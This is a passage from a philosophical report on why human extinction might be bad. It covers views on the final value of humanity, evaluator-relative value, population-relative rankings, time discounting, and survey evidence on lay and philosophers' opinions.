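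Cholbi (2015), in *Time, Value, and Collective Immortality*, replies that someone with none of these features could have at least as much reason to hope that humanity continues. He imagines a person who thinks that only experiences have value and who judges actions by their total consequences. She doesn't care whether her own values survive, and she doesn't see her life as a story that needs other people to finish it. Galen Strawson calls people who don't see their lives as stories "Episodic". She can still be distressed by what the last generation would go through, and she can want humanity to last because more time allows more good things to happen. Cholbi says this answers Lenman as well as Scheffler.

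Cholbi also points out that it is hard to avoid adding up gains and losses once we have to make a decision. Suppose that pollution is causing the population to fall quickly, and that we could ensure there are future generations, but their lives would be barely worth living. Scheffler may be right that we would first feel shock, but no reasonable person would then decide what to do without considering how well those future people would live. Few of us would keep humanity going whatever the consequences just so that people would continue to hold our values.

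Whether Cholbi's imagined impersonal person has as much reason to want humanity to survive as Scheffler's people do depends on the case. In the infertility case, the last generation might live comfortably, and if its members were Episodic, the lack of successors would not spoil the story of their lives. Compassion for them would then give us little reason to regret extinction, so nearly all of the impersonal reason would have to come from the good lives that would otherwise have followed. This requires two premises that have raised problems throughout this report: that good lives make the history of the world better even when nobody would have missed them, and that future lives will mostly be good. Cholbi grants that the second is contingent. If both are true, the impersonal person has an enormous reason to want humanity to survive. If the first is false, she may have almost none, while Scheffler's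 people still have theirs.

### Value in humanity itself

Some philosophers want a reason against extinction that doesn't depend on our attachments or on counting new lives as gains. Johann Frick argued in 2017 that humanity has final value, meaning it is valuable for its own sake, as natural wonders, great works of art and cultures are. Responding properly to something with final value includes being disposed to make sure it survives. Someone who appreciates Vermeer wants his paintings to last, but needn't think the world would be better with more of them. Likewise, on Frick's view, we can have a reason to want humanity to continue even if we have no reason to create happy people as such. He accepts that this reason can give way if future lives would be very bad.

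If Frick is right, human extinction matters from more than just a human point of view. A visitor with no human ties could recognise humanity's value, as we can recognise the value of a coral reef. But the visitor would need to know what counts as humanity, and *‘Humanity’* argues that this depends on what we value about human beings.

The philosopher Jonathan Bennett thought it would be a shame if the human story stopped soon, because it is exciting and includes long-term endeavours that aren't yet complete. He regarded this as a personal preference, but Knutzen (2023), in *Unfinished Business*, tries to turn it into a reason that other people could share. Knutzen distinguishes projects worth continuing, such as art, from projects worth completing, such as science. Science aims at a systematic understanding of nature and can make progress towards it, whereas art has no goal that artists are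 getting closer to. On this view, extinction would be bad partly because it would stop projects like science before they were finished.

Knutzen contrasts this with Scheffler's view that people want what they already value to last, a desire that would be satisfied if culture never changed again. He also denies that progress is valuable only for the welfare it brings. Suppose we can choose between a long future in which people discover little and a shorter one in which they fulfil humanity's cultural potential. The average life is equally good in both, so the longer future contains more welfare. Knutzen thinks the shorter one would be more meaningful, and that this gives us at least some reason to choose it.

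An opponent might compare science to a human chain of lights whose beautiful pattern is visible only from space, where no one will ever see it. Forming the chain would be pointless if the participants got nothing out of it. Knutzen replies that science is different because it pursues something worth having. He says its value is impersonal in the limited sense that it doesn't matter who continues the work, but this requires no cosmic purpose and no standpoint far removed from ordinary human interests.

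If Knutzen is right, Lenman gave up too quickly on the idea that history could have a goal. Lenman was looking for a grand vision of the whole of human history, but Knutzen's argument needs only particular projects that are under way. Oddly, though, his view implies that if scientists one day understood everything they could, and humanity had finished its other projects too, the reason to survive that these projects provide would disappear, however much people were enjoying their lives. This is less of a problem for Knutzen because he thinks lost welfare is probably also part of what makes extinction bad.

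### Is welfare enough?

Fanciullo's *Why Prevent Human Extinction?* argues that welfare alone explains why we should prevent extinction. Imagine two million future lives, each worth +1 at first, that we change one at a time to −1. If only welfare counts, survival is better than extinction until we have changed exactly half of them. Now suppose that humanity itself has an additional value of 1,000. Survival then remains better until we have changed 500 more lives. Fanciullo asks what could justify choosing 1,000 rather than ten or a million.

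Defenders of the additional value could say that it disappears as soon as total welfare becomes negative. But then it would settle the comparison against extinction only when total welfare was exactly zero, and Fanciullo doubts that a value that matters only in that case is worth believing in. Defenders could also say that some of these futures are only imprecisely equal to extinction, as Einstein's genius may be imprecisely equal to Bach's. Fanciullo replies that we still have to say where the imprecision ends and extinction becomes better.

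The argument shows that people who believe in values besides welfare should be able to say how much those values weigh against welfare, and can't. It doesn't show that there are no such values. No one can say how many broken legs would be as bad as one death, but we still think both are bad. People who care only about welfare can have a similar problem. For example, McMahan's view seems to put *w* between zero and one, but it doesn't determine the exact value.

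Counting only welfare also has a drawback, which Owen Clifton's *Does the value of rational activity explain the badness of human extinction?* describes. A dystopia could contain more total happiness than a utopia, for example because many more people live in it. If only welfare counts, losing that dystopia would be worse than losing the utopia, but most of us think losing the utopia would be far worse.

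### Size, perspective and being alone

Frank Ramsey, a philosopher and mathematician at Cambridge in the 1920s, said that the vastness of the heavens didn't make him feel humble, because stars can't think or love. He didn't see size as a merit, and took no credit for weighing nearly seventeen stone himself. He described his picture of the world as "drawn in perspective", with human beings in the foreground and the stars as small as threepenny bits.

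This sounds like Williams's view, but Kahane points out that Ramsey also said he didn't really believe in astronomy, except as a complicated way of describing sensations. Ramsey was therefore an anti-realist about the stars as well as about value. Kahane thinks that someone who does believe in astronomy could still accept Ramsey's picture, and could do so from the cosmic standpoint.

His argument depends on a distinction between value and significance. A thing's significance is how much attention it deserves given everything else in view. A tragic accident may fill pages of the *Didcot Gazette* but get only a footnote in a history of Oxfordshire, although it was just as bad for the victims. It is less significant in the history because many other events also deserve attention, not because the county is large. The universe is vast, but as far as we know it contains almost nothing else that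 deserves attention. If the only sentient beings are on Earth, then everything that matters in the universe may be here, and value may end when life on Earth does.

Nagel wrote that our death seems unimportant when viewed from outside. Kahane replies that if we are alone in the universe, this is false of the species, even if it is true of each of us. He admits that we share the planet with other sentient animals, so he must also claim that human intelligence brings a distinctive kind of value, or at least a greater capacity for well-being. If the universe is full of civilisations, he thinks our extinction would matter much less. No one has found life beyond the Earth, so Kahane regards the question as open.

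He is probably right about how much attention our extinction would deserve from someone with the whole universe in view. It doesn't follow that extinction would be a smaller loss in a crowded universe. A doctor has as much reason to save a patient in a city of a million people as in a village of a hundred. Suppose that a thousand other civilisations have futures as good as ours. On the total view, our extinction removes *F*, the welfare of everyone who would come after us, whether or not those civilisations exist. Their existence only reduces *F* as a share of all future welfare, from the whole to about a thousandth.

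Kahane also argues that the loss itself would be greater if we are alone. He thinks intelligent life is more valuable if it exists nowhere else, just as the remains of an ancient statue are more valuable if few others like it survive. This is plausible if we value humanity as Frick does, as something to preserve alongside great works of art, but less plausible if what matters is how people's lives go. Kahane himself says that a pain is exactly as bad in an infinite universe as in a tiny one, and a happy life is presumably just as good in either.

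## Can two people rank the same futures differently and both be right?

Suppose a nuclear war leaves only a few thousand survivors. In one future, Jones's daughter survives and Smith's son dies. In another, Smith's son survives and Jones's daughter dies. The two futures are otherwise the same in every way that matters. Jones thinks the first is better, Smith thinks the second is, and neither has any facts wrong. Perhaps both are right, though a total utilitarian would say that the futures are equally good and that both fathers are forgivably mistaken.

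The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen developed this idea in the early 1980s. In reply, Regan (1983), in *Against Evaluator Relativity*, considers moral theories on which each of us should bring about the best outcome we can. If value is evaluator-relative, such a theory might require Jones to give extra weight to his own children's welfare and Smith to do the same for his. This needn't be arbitrary, because both fathers follow the same rule. It would be arbitrary to require Jones to value wilderness and Smith to ignore it if nothing about the two men explained the difference. Regan notes that Sen seemed to favour evaluator-relative theories but did not recommend adopting one.

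### Judging from a position

In a later lecture, *Objectivity and Position*, Sen (1992) argued that a judgement can depend on where the judge stands without being subjective. The moon looks small from the Earth. Anyone else here can confirm this, and the fact that the moon looked big to Neil Armstrong doesn't refute it. Sen calls such judgements positionally objective because anyone in the same position could make them. He contrasts this with trans-positional objectivity, which we reach by comparing and combining what people observe from different positions. He thinks Nagel's view from nowhere can only be constructed in this second way.

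Sen applies the idea to outcomes. After Macbeth murders Duncan, everyone in Scotland might agree about what happened, but Macbeth has reason to view it differently because he did it. Similarly, a technician who carelessly released a virus that would end humanity would have reason to view that outcome differently than a farmer on another continent would. Any other technician who had done the same would have the same reason.

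Whether a judgment is positionally objective depends on what we include in the position. Sen imagines a terrified man who mistakes a rolled umbrella for a gun. If his terror is part of his position, then anyone in that position would see a gun, and the mistake becomes positionally objective. Sen accepts this and thinks it can help explain how people behave. But we could also include all the preferences of the woman who would welcome a quiet planet in her position. Anyone in it would then agree with her, so their agreement would be no evidence that she is right. Being a parent, being human or living in the twenty-first century are more useful positions, because people can share them and still disagree. The human standpoint that Williams defended would be one of these.

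Regan doubts that outcomes look different from different positions in the way that physical objects do. Sen had pointed out that Mount Everest can be beautiful from five miles to the south but not from five miles to the east. Regan agrees, and explains the difference by the different patterns of light that reach the two viewers. But suppose Jones's son Tommy breaks his leg. Jones calls this terrible, while Smith thinks it is a shame but not as bad as Jones says. They are judging the same broken leg, and no "moral light" reaches them differently. Regan can accept something close to Sen's idea, that Jones ought to care more about the leg than Smith does, but this seems to him a different claim.

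If we follow Regan's suggestion, Jones and Smith can agree that the two futures after the war are equally good, and also that each should care more about the one in which his own child lives. In *Values, Reasons and Perspectives*, Thomas (1997) asks whether two people can accept that the values in a situation are the same for both of them and still reach different conclusions about what they ought to do. Thomas thinks our first response must be that they can't, because people's reasons depend on the values they see in a situation. But this may not hold where love is involved, since Jones's reason to save his daughter may simply be that she is his daughter, not that the world is better with her in it than with Smith's son.

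### Is "better relative to me" a kind of better?

Schroeder (2007), in *Teleology, Agent-Relative Value, and ‘Good’*, complains that nobody has explained what "better relative to Jones" means. It can't mean "better for Jones". Jones may have a duty to give his daughter the last place in a shelter, and people who believe in relative value want to call this outcome better relative to him, even though it is much worse for him. It can't mean "better as Jones sees it" either, if that only describes what Jones believes. If the two futures are in fact equally good, Jones and Smith are both wrong, but relative value was supposed to allow both to be right.

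We could treat "better relative to" as a technical term and define it by its role in the theory, much as physicists define "electron". Schroeder answers with a parody theory, in which everyone ought to bring about whatever is most "orange relative to" them. If "better relative to" is only a technical term, the two theories differ only in their labels. Nobody is drawn to the orange theory, so the original's appeal must come from the ordinary word "better". Its defenders still have to show that "better relative to" means anything like what we ordinarily mean by "better".

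Thomas Hurka, Michael Smith and Douglas Portmore try to connect "better relative to someone" with "better" by defining both in terms of preferences. On their proposal, an outcome is better relative to Jones if it is fitting for Jones to prefer it, and better without qualification if it is fitting for everyone to prefer it. Schroeder thinks the two definitions don't work together. His example is a man who can prevent two murders only by committing one, but extinction raises the same problem. Suppose humanity can survive only if Jones's daughter dies, and that otherwise she and everyone else will live out their lives comfortably as the last generation. Many of us think survival would be better. But if it is fitting for Jones to prefer that his daughter live, then it isn't fitting for everyone to prefer survival, so by their definition survival isn't better.

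A defender could reply that what is simply better is what someone with no special ties should prefer. Survival could then be better even though Jones may prefer extinction. Schroeder does not claim his objection is conclusive, and this reply seems a reasonable way round it. However, the result is hard to tell apart from Regan's suggestion, since on both views there is one impartial ranking and some people have good reason to care more about something else.

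*Good, Good For, and Good Relative To* also distinguishes relative goodness from what is good for someone. It analyses relative goodness as goodness from a person's point of view, and proposes that the person's attitudes for and against things determine that point of view. This is clearer than leaving the term undefined, but it brings relative value close to subjectivism. Extinction could be good relative to the woman who would welcome it, just because she would.

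Expressivists have a different problem, because they must explain what attitude such judgements express. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agent-Centered Teleology* raises this problem about egoists, who think that each person should aim at a different outcome. An egoist who says so is not just expressing approval of whatever benefits himself. Gibbard's account of plans suggests an answer. A third person can plan to prefer the daughter's survival if ever in Jones's position, and the son's survival if ever in Smith's.

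### Relative value and relative truth

None of this requires truth to be relative. If a future is better relative to Jones, then Smith and a stranger can both accept that it is better relative to Jones. This is why someone can be both a realist and an egoist.

But Jones will probably just say "it would be better if she lived", without adding "relative to me". Some defenders of relative value suggest that "better" means "better relative to the speaker", much as "I" refers to the speaker. Jones and Smith would then both be speaking the truth, without contradicting each other. Schroeder thinks this gets the language wrong. Smith can easily say, "Jones speaks truly when he says 'I am in Boston', but I am not in Boston." It would be very strange for him to say, "Jones speaks truly when he says that his daughter's survival would be better, but it would not be better."

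Relativism about truth, by contrast, holds that Jones and Smith mean the same thing by "better" and that Smith denies exactly what Jones asserts, yet the claim is true from Jones's standpoint and false from Smith's. Similarly, on some theories of tense, the claim that it is raining stays the same all day while its truth changes with the weather. Schroeder finds it hard to see how standpoints could work like times. "Jim is taller than Andy" may be true this year and false next year, but it doesn't become false because someone else considers it. A relativist could answer that truth depends on standpoint only for some subjects, including value.

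The difference affects what we say about someone who denies that extinction would be bad. If badness is evaluator-relative, her denial and our claim that it would be bad may both be true, because they are about badness relative to different people. If truth is relative, we really disagree with her, and have to accept that her denial is true from her standpoint.

### A ranking for each population

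So far, the judges have been people who exist whichever future comes about. Extinction is different because it changes who exists. Sen noticed that this is a problem for contractualists, because a fixed group of people can't settle the matter by agreement when the number of people is part of what they are deciding. Adam Smith's impartial spectator, who judges from outside, can still reach a coherent verdict, but Sen adds that it lacks the moral force of an agreement among everyone involved.

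The economist Partha Dasgupta argues in *Lives and well-being* (1988) that never existing isn't a state anyone can be in, and that we should not expect one overall ethical ordering when the size of future generations depends on our choice. In later work, he gives each possible population its own ranking, in which its members count for more than other people. According to *Partha Dasgupta. Time and the Generations*, a book review, he now calls his view "Generation-Relative Utilitarianism", and the decision-maker chooses as a potential parent would.

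In their symposium *The Value of a Person*, Broome and Morton (1994) discuss the common intuition that creating a happy person is neither good nor bad in itself. The philosopher John Broome describes a problem with this intuition. Suppose a couple can have no child, have a child whose lifetime welfare will be 1, or have the same child with a welfare of 2, and nobody else will be affected. If creating her is neutral, having no child is exactly as good as having her at 1, and exactly as good as having her at 2. It seems to follow that having her at 1 is as good as having her at 2, which is false. Giving each population its own ranking might be attractive because it avoids this contradiction. The people who already exist can treat all three options as equally good, while the population that includes the child ranks 2 above 1.

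Broome then considers parents who have one child and might have another. If they stop at one, that child's welfare will be 5. If they have a second, they can favour the first child, giving the two 6 and 1, or share equally, giving each 4. Dasgupta recommends deciding in two stages. The parents first find the best option for each possible population. For the family with two children, this is the equal split, since its total is 8 rather than 7. They then compare it with having no second child, using the ranking of the family that already exists. In this ranking, the second child's welfare has weight *k*, so stopping at one child is worth 5 and the equal split is worth 4 + 4*k*. They should therefore stop at one if *k* is less than a quarter.

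Broome objects, first, that *k* has to be zero if creating a happy person is neutral. Dasgupta defends a low weight by comparing possible people to outsiders, who have weaker claims on a family than its own members do, but even a close family can't ignore outsiders completely. Broome also thinks the comparison misrepresents the intuition, which is that the child, unlike an outsider hoping to be let in, has no interest in being created.

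His other objection concerns the two stages. Suppose the parents could settle how to divide their resources before conceiving the second child. It seems clear that they ought to choose the equal split over the other way of having her. But 6 and 1 ranks higher for them whenever 6 + *k* is greater than 4 + 4*k*, that is, whenever *k* is less than two thirds. So they can't work out what they ought to do from a ranking that is supposed to express what is morally better from their standpoint. Broome concludes that he doesn't know what relative betterness is. Schroeder made much the same complaint about the relative value of outcomes for individuals.

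*Repugnance and replacement*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, defends a view like Dasgupta's. If we created extra people and kept most of the resources for ourselves, all of us together, including the newcomers, would judge that sharing would have been better. We should therefore rule out the selfish option in advance. If we don't create extra people, we wrong nobody, because no newcomers would exist to have claims.

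When we apply this reasoning to extinction, it can lead to the odd result that we choose to die out only because there was a fairer way to survive. Let Broome's first child stand for the present generation and the second for all later ones. Dying out gives the present generation 5. Surviving selfishly gives it 6 and later people 1, and surviving fairly gives both 4. We first rule out selfish survival because fair survival would be better for the same people. If *k* is zero, we then prefer extinction to fair survival, since 5 is more than 4. But if fair survival had not been possible, we would have chosen selfish survival over extinction, because it is better for everyone alive now and gives later people lives worth living.

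### When the choice decides who counts

On another view, called actualism, the ranking depends on which people actually exist, now or later. We could then ignore people who are never born because of extinction, but still take full account of future people if humanity survives.

Suppose extinction would give present people a total welfare of 100, while survival would give them 95 and future people 50. People who don't exist in an outcome contribute zero to it. If humanity dies out, only present people ever exist, and judged by their welfare, extinction was better, 100 against 95. If humanity survives, future people count too, and survival was better, 145 against 100. So whichever outcome we choose turns out to be the better one.

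Now change the figures. Extinction gives present people 95. Survival gives them 100, but future people have miserable lives, with a total of −50.

| Choice | People whose welfare counts | Extinction | Survival | Better outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Those who exist if humanity dies out | 100 | 95 | Extinction |
| First | Those who exist if humanity survives | 100 | 145 | Survival |
| Second | Those who exist if humanity dies out | 95 | 100 | Survival |
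| Second | Those who exist if humanity survives | 95 | 50 | Extinction |

In the second choice, whichever option we choose turns out to be the worse one. If we expect humanity to die out, only present people count, so we should try to survive. But once we expect humanity to survive, future people count as well, so we should let it die out.

We want to know which outcome is better so that we can decide what to do. If the answer depends on our decision, we can't use it to make that decision. In the first choice, a government that wanted extinction could make extinction the better outcome by choosing it. Greaves's doubts about rankings that depend on which outcome is actual apply directly to actualism.

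Actualists can reply that the first choice isn't so troubling, because perhaps we may choose either option. A couple may be content without children and equally content after having one, and we don't usually think their contentment must be a mistake in one of the two cases. Morton gives a related answer in his half of the symposium. He sees no formal problem in treating the creation of people as morally indifferent, as long as we accept that some outcomes are incomparable in value. Extinction and survival might then be incomparable in the first choice.

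The second choice is harder to defend in this way, because both options look wrong rather than acceptable. An actualist could recommend the option with the smaller shortfall, which is extinction, since it falls short by 5 and survival by 45. This seems sensible, because survival would create a great deal of misery for a small gain. But neither population's ranking gives us a reason to compare the two shortfalls. To compare them, we have to set aside both populations' standpoints and judge the options by a common standard, which actualism was supposed to make unnecessary.

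Alternatively, we could count only people who will exist whatever we do. Their ranking doesn't change with the decision. It favours extinction in the first choice and survival in the second, but in the second it ignores the misery of future people. Dasgupta's view avoids this by giving future people some weight, *k*. From the present population's standpoint, survival is better in the first choice if 95 + 50*k* is greater than 100, and extinction is better in the second if 95 is greater than 100 − 50*k*. Both require *k* to be more than a tenth. This gives a stable ranking that takes future misery into account, but the same weight also makes future happiness count, which conflicts with the idea that creating happy people is neutral. To avoid that conflict, we would have to weigh happiness and misery differently, as in the Asymmetry.

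### A standpoint in time

When someone lives is also part of their standpoint. Suppose we discount welfare by 1% for each year that separates us from it. A life 500 years from now would then count for about 0.7% as much as a similar life today, and saving one person now would matter more than saving a hundred people then. Economists call this rate the rate of pure time preference, and often write it as *δ*. They also discount future goods for other reasons, such as uncertainty, which Greaves considers separately in a survey of the debate.

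A 1% discount rate greatly reduces the importance of Parfit's billion years. With a steady population and constant welfare, all future years together count for only about as much as the next hundred would without discounting. If the people alive now die off evenly over the next eighty years, the welfare of everyone who comes later (*F*) shrinks from millions of times the remaining welfare of those alive now (*L*) to a little over twice *L*. Parfit's claim that going from the 99% war to extinction is worse than the 99% war itself is still true at 1%, but it is false at rates above about 2%.

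Someone living 500 years from now is unlikely to accept these weights. If she discounts lives by their distance from her own time, whether past or future, her contemporaries count in full and we count for 0.7%. From her standpoint, saving the hundred people was obviously better. If everyone had to discount from our time, she would have to agree that a life today matters about 145 times as much as her own, and it is hard to see why she should.

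In *The Wellbeing of Future Generations*, Broome asks whether we should discount later people's wellbeing when we compare the general goodness of different ways the world might go. That question is about a single ranking, and our disagreement with the woman in the future suggests that we shouldn't. Discounting is easier to defend if we claim only that each generation has special reasons to care about those close to it, rather than that later people simply matter less. She and we would then both be right, as Jones and Smith might be.

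In the talk *The Only Ethical Argument for Positive Delta?*, Mogensen traces this defence to economists, perhaps starting with Kenneth Arrow. Nicholas Stern, who wrote an influential report on the economics of climate change, called it the "only ethical argument for positive δ that has some traction". In the article *The only ethical argument for positive δ?*, Mogensen (2022) calls the idea "discounting for kinship". He replies to Parfit's objections but acknowledges some apparent limitations. He argues that these largely disappear when the decision concerns the global community, as with climate change.

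The scale of the decision might matter because, for an individual, closeness in time is a poor guide to other kinds of closeness. A woman may care more about her own great-grandchildren than about a stranger's child born next week. But for humanity as a whole, the next generation is its children and the one after that its grandchildren, so people nearer in time are also closer kin. Decisions about extinction concern all of humanity, so if Mogensen is right, they may be among the best cases for discounting for kinship.

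Even so, partiality doesn't seem to support a constant discount rate. At 1% a year, someone living 1,000 years from now counts about 1/145 as much as someone living 500 years from now. It is hard to see how we could be so much closer to one of these distant strangers than to the other, even if we are probably closer to our grandchildren than to either. If everyone beyond some point gets the same small weight instead, a long enough future can still outweigh the present. Partiality also seems to matter less when we might do serious harm. A father may buy his daughter a bicycle instead of giving the money to strangers, but he may not poison the strangers' well to pay for it. If we bury nuclear waste that will kill people in a thousand years, our closer ties to people today do little to excuse the harm.

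Beard and Kaczmarek (2024), in *Existential Risk, Astronomical Waste, and the Reasonableness of a Pure Time Preference*, argue that our concern for future wellbeing should decline over time. They appeal to equality, special duties, the fact that future people's existence is contingent, and overlaps in moral concern. Part of their case is about how to distribute concern fairly when we can affect only the future. We can help people twenty generations from now, and so can every generation in between, but none of those later generations can help us. If each generation gave full weight to everyone who came after it, people in the distant future would receive far more concern than we do.

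This is a plausible reason to leave some problems to later generations. We needn't build sea walls for the year 2500 if people in 2450 will be able to build better ones. But it is a weak reason to discount the loss from human extinction this century. People in 2500 could share our concern with the generations in between only if those generations existed, and extinction would prevent their births too.

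## Does disagreement about extinction show that there is no fact?

Philosophers have argued for decades about whether the loss of future lives matters, and they are still far from agreeing. Some people take this as evidence that there is no fact to be right about. How strong that evidence is depends on what the disagreement is about, so it helps to start with what people think.

### What people think when someone asks them

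Parfit guessed that most people would see a greater difference between peace and a war that kills 99% of humanity than between that war and one that kills everyone. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) tested a version of this in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*. Participants ranked three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that immediately kills 80% of the world's population, and one that kills 100%. Those who ranked them in that order, from best to worst, then said whether the difference was greater between the first and second outcomes or between the second and third. The researchers counted those who chose the second and third as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

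Some participants read different versions. In one, the victims were zebras. In another, the catastrophe made people sterile but killed no one. A third included a reminder to consider the long-term consequences and an explanation that humanity could recover from the smaller catastrophe and go on to a long future. In a fourth, any surviving humanity would enjoy a very long future with no war, crime or depression.

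| Version | British sample | US sample | Oxford students | People devoted to reducing existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra information | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | – | – |
| Sterilisation | 47% | 29% | – | – |
| Long-term reminder | 50% | 39% | – | – |
| Utopian future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

The samples had 1,251, 855, 196 and 71 people. In the two general samples, every difference from the basic version was statistically significant except the one for sterilisation in the US.

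Schubert and colleagues conclude that most people focus on the deaths and neglect the future. The figures support this, although reminding participants to consider the long term may also have steered them towards the answer the researchers expected. The table also leaves out everyone who did not give the expected ranking. Among those who read the basic version, this excluded 17% of the British participants and a third of the Oxford students. Anyone who thought extinction better than the alternatives would have been excluded too.

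A commenter on *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, a forum post about the study, found the result hard to reconcile with another survey, in which most people said future generations matter as much as the present one. But someone can think that future people will matter as much as we do if they exist, and still see no great loss if they never exist.

The team itself collected the US and Oxford samples to try to replicate its British result. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, asked a simpler question, whether extinction within the next hundred years would be good, bad or neither. In two US samples and one Chinese sample, between 66% and 70% said bad, 7% to 9% said good, and the rest said neither. They didn't test whether people find extinction uniquely bad, so the evidence on that point still seems to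 come mainly from the original samples.

### What philosophers think

There seem to be no published figures on what philosophers think about extinction itself. In Daily Nous' *What Do Philosophers Think About Human Extinction?*, Torres invited philosophers to take a survey of about fifty questions. One reader pointed out that the statement "A world without humanity would, all things considered, be good" could mean that such a world would be better than nothing or better than a world with people in it. Another had answered "neither agree nor disagree" to many questions, saying that they called for predictions nobody is qualified to make.

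We know more about philosophers' metaethics. *Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers, 2023) reports a 2020 survey that 1,785 philosophers completed, 23% of those invited. Of those who answered the question, 62% accepted or leaned towards moral realism, 26% accepted or leaned towards anti-realism, and 12% gave some other answer. Realism was a little more common among specialists. In leading departments, 68% of meta-ethicists and 74% of normative ethicists favoured it, according to the blog post *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*. Expertise may explain the difference, but people who think ethics has true answers may also be more likely to specialise in it.

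These figures don't show that most philosophers agree with Parfit. In a more detailed question, only 27% chose non-naturalism, the family of views closest to his. Naturalist realism, on which moral facts are natural facts, got 32%, constructivism 21%, expressivism 11% and error theory 5%. Respondents may also have understood "realism" in different ways. *I think there's enormous variation in what people mean by "moral realism"* argues that they did, though much of the evidence behind that post concerns the general public.

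### Where the disagreement comes from

Some of the disagreement about extinction is about what the future will be like. In a separate US sample of 183 people, Schubert and colleagues found that those who expected a better future tended to think extinction worse, with a correlation of 0.51. Believing that a new happy person makes the world better was less strongly correlated with thinking extinction worse, at 0.22. This suggests that people's judgments about extinction depend more on their forecasts than on their views about population ethics, though people who are fond of humanity may also be inclined to predict that it will do well.

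But people can agree on a forecast and still disagree about how to weigh the suffering in it. In *Would extinction be so bad?*, Crisp (2021) imagines that an asteroid is about to end all life on Earth and that you could deflect it. He borrows a test from the philosopher C. I. Lewis and imagines living through all the experiences, good and bad, that will occur if life goes on. Crisp says he would turn down the chance to live through them.

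Crisp then considers whether some pains are so bad that nothing can make up for them. Suppose you can either cease to exist now or go through an hour of torture by electric shock, followed by as much happiness as you like. He thinks it is not unreasonable to believe that no amount of happiness could outweigh the hour. If so, letting the asteroid hit would have the best outcome. On this view, the calculation of *B* − *wG* fails even if *w* is 1, because no amount of happiness in *G* can outweigh the worst suffering in *B*.

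An opponent can point out that we accept small risks of agony for ordinary pleasures. If enough people drive to restaurants, it is practically certain that someone will burn to death on the way, yet hardly anyone thinks we should stop going out to dinner. Crisp could answer that we are careless about agony because we don't understand it. He cites a torture victim who found it impossible to convey what it was like, and Harriet Martineau, who suffered terribly from a tumour but found during a remission that she could no longer remember the pain. If they are right, almost nobody is in a good position to compare agony with ordinary pleasures, because people who are comfortable can't fully imagine the agony and people in agony probably can't fully appreciate the pleasures.

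People also disagree about what new lives add to an outcome. *Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola 2022) describes a world that goes from 1 billion happy and 1.5 billion unhappy people to 3 billion happy and 2 billion unhappy people over forty years. To decide whether the world has improved, we have to compare 2 billion extra happy lives with half a billion extra unhappy ones. If the happiness and unhappiness are equally intense, and happiness in new lives counts *w* times as much as unhappiness, the world is better when *w* is more than a quarter.

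People who value new happy lives can still disagree about whether the total value of those lives has a limit. Suppose only one person in ten billion has a miserable life, and each miserable life takes away 1 unit of value. If the value of all the happy lives together can never exceed 1,000 units, then a future with more than ten trillion people is worse than no future, however happy the rest are. Parfit found a similar implication absurd and concluded that the value of good lives has no upper limit.

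Metaethical disagreement is different again, because a realist and an expressivist may both want to deflect the asteroid, and for the same reasons.

### Mackie's argument

Mackie did not claim that disagreement alone shows there are no moral facts. Scientists disagree too, but he thought this was because they draw speculative conclusions from inadequate evidence, and he doubted that moral disagreement could be explained in the same way. He thought moral codes differ because they reflect different ways of life. On his view, for example, people approve of monogamy because they live in monogamous societies, not the other way round. He thought this explained the differences better than the idea that everyone perceives the same objective values but most people perceive them badly.

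This explanation fits marriage better than it fits extinction. If opinions about extinction simply reflected ways of life, we might expect American and Chinese participants to differ considerably, but they gave almost the same answers. Most of the disagreement was within each country. The Chinese sample had only 143 people, however, all recruited online. An anti-realist could appeal to temperament instead, since Schubert and colleagues found that optimists think extinction worse. But optimists also tend to expect a better future, so they may just be making a different forecast.

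Realists reply that people also disagree about subjects where there clearly are facts. When Bourget and Chalmers asked which interpretation of quantum mechanics is correct, no answer got more than 22%. Few people would conclude from this that there is no fact about how the physical world works. Realists can add that much of the disagreement about extinction is about what life will be like in a thousand years, for which we have very poor evidence, and that Mackie did not think this kind of disagreement threatened realism.

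That can't be the whole explanation. In the utopian version of the experiment, everyone read the same cheerful forecast, yet 23% of the British participants and 33% of the Americans did not find extinction uniquely bad. Some of them may not have believed the forecast, but others probably care less about lives that never begin. Mackie's argument is strongest for this group, because no discovery about the future would change their minds.

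Another problem for the argument is that philosophers also disagree about metaethics. If persistent disagreement shows that there is no fact, then the split between 62% and 26% shows that there is no fact about whether moral realism is true, and Mackie was not right to deny it. He could reply that his argument was about the best explanation of moral disagreement in particular. That seems fair, but then he needs a good explanation for each dispute he wants to debunk and can't rely on disagreement alone.

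### Is ethics too young to judge?

Parfit responded to such disagreement at the end of *Reasons and Persons* by arguing that we should give ethics more time. He thought belief in God had long prevented the free development of moral reasoning, and that few people had studied non-religious ethics systematically before about 1960. We can't yet tell whether moral philosophers will come to agree as mathematicians do, so he thought it was not irrational to have high hopes.

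Sixty years is short compared with the history of mathematics, but it is long enough to look for signs of progress. Bourget and Chalmers compared the answers that the same philosophers gave in 2009 and 2020, and found that support for most positions had changed by less than two percentage points. In normative ethics, deontology, consequentialism and virtue ethics each still have the support of about a third of philosophers. There are some signs of agreement in population ethics, where much work has tried to avoid what Parfit called the repugnant conclusion. This is the total view's implication that a huge population with lives barely worth living can be better than a smaller, very happy one. In *What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?*, Zuber, Venkatesh and 27 colleagues agree that avoiding this conclusion should no longer be the field's central goal. But they could agree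 on that without agreeing on how to solve the problem.

In *On What Matters*, Parfit made the stronger claim that people would have similar normative beliefs if they knew all the relevant facts, understood the arguments and were free from distorting influences. He accepted that if we had good reason to think people would still disagree deeply in such conditions, we could not reasonably believe that we were the ones who could see the truth. He also thought that if nobody could see any normative truths, we could not rationally believe that there were any.

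Much of the hope for agreement about extinction rests on reflection. Schubert and colleagues found that people who did better on a test of reflective thinking were more likely to find extinction uniquely bad, and they suggest that deliberation may lead people to that view. But they compared different people and did not track whether anyone changed their mind after thinking longer. When Coleman and colleagues trained people for ten to fifteen minutes to weigh the probability of a disaster against its size, the training did not change how much priority they gave to preventing extinction. Such brief training is far from ideal reflection, but the result does not support the idea that people agree once they have learned to reason about risk.

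### What the impossibility theorems prove

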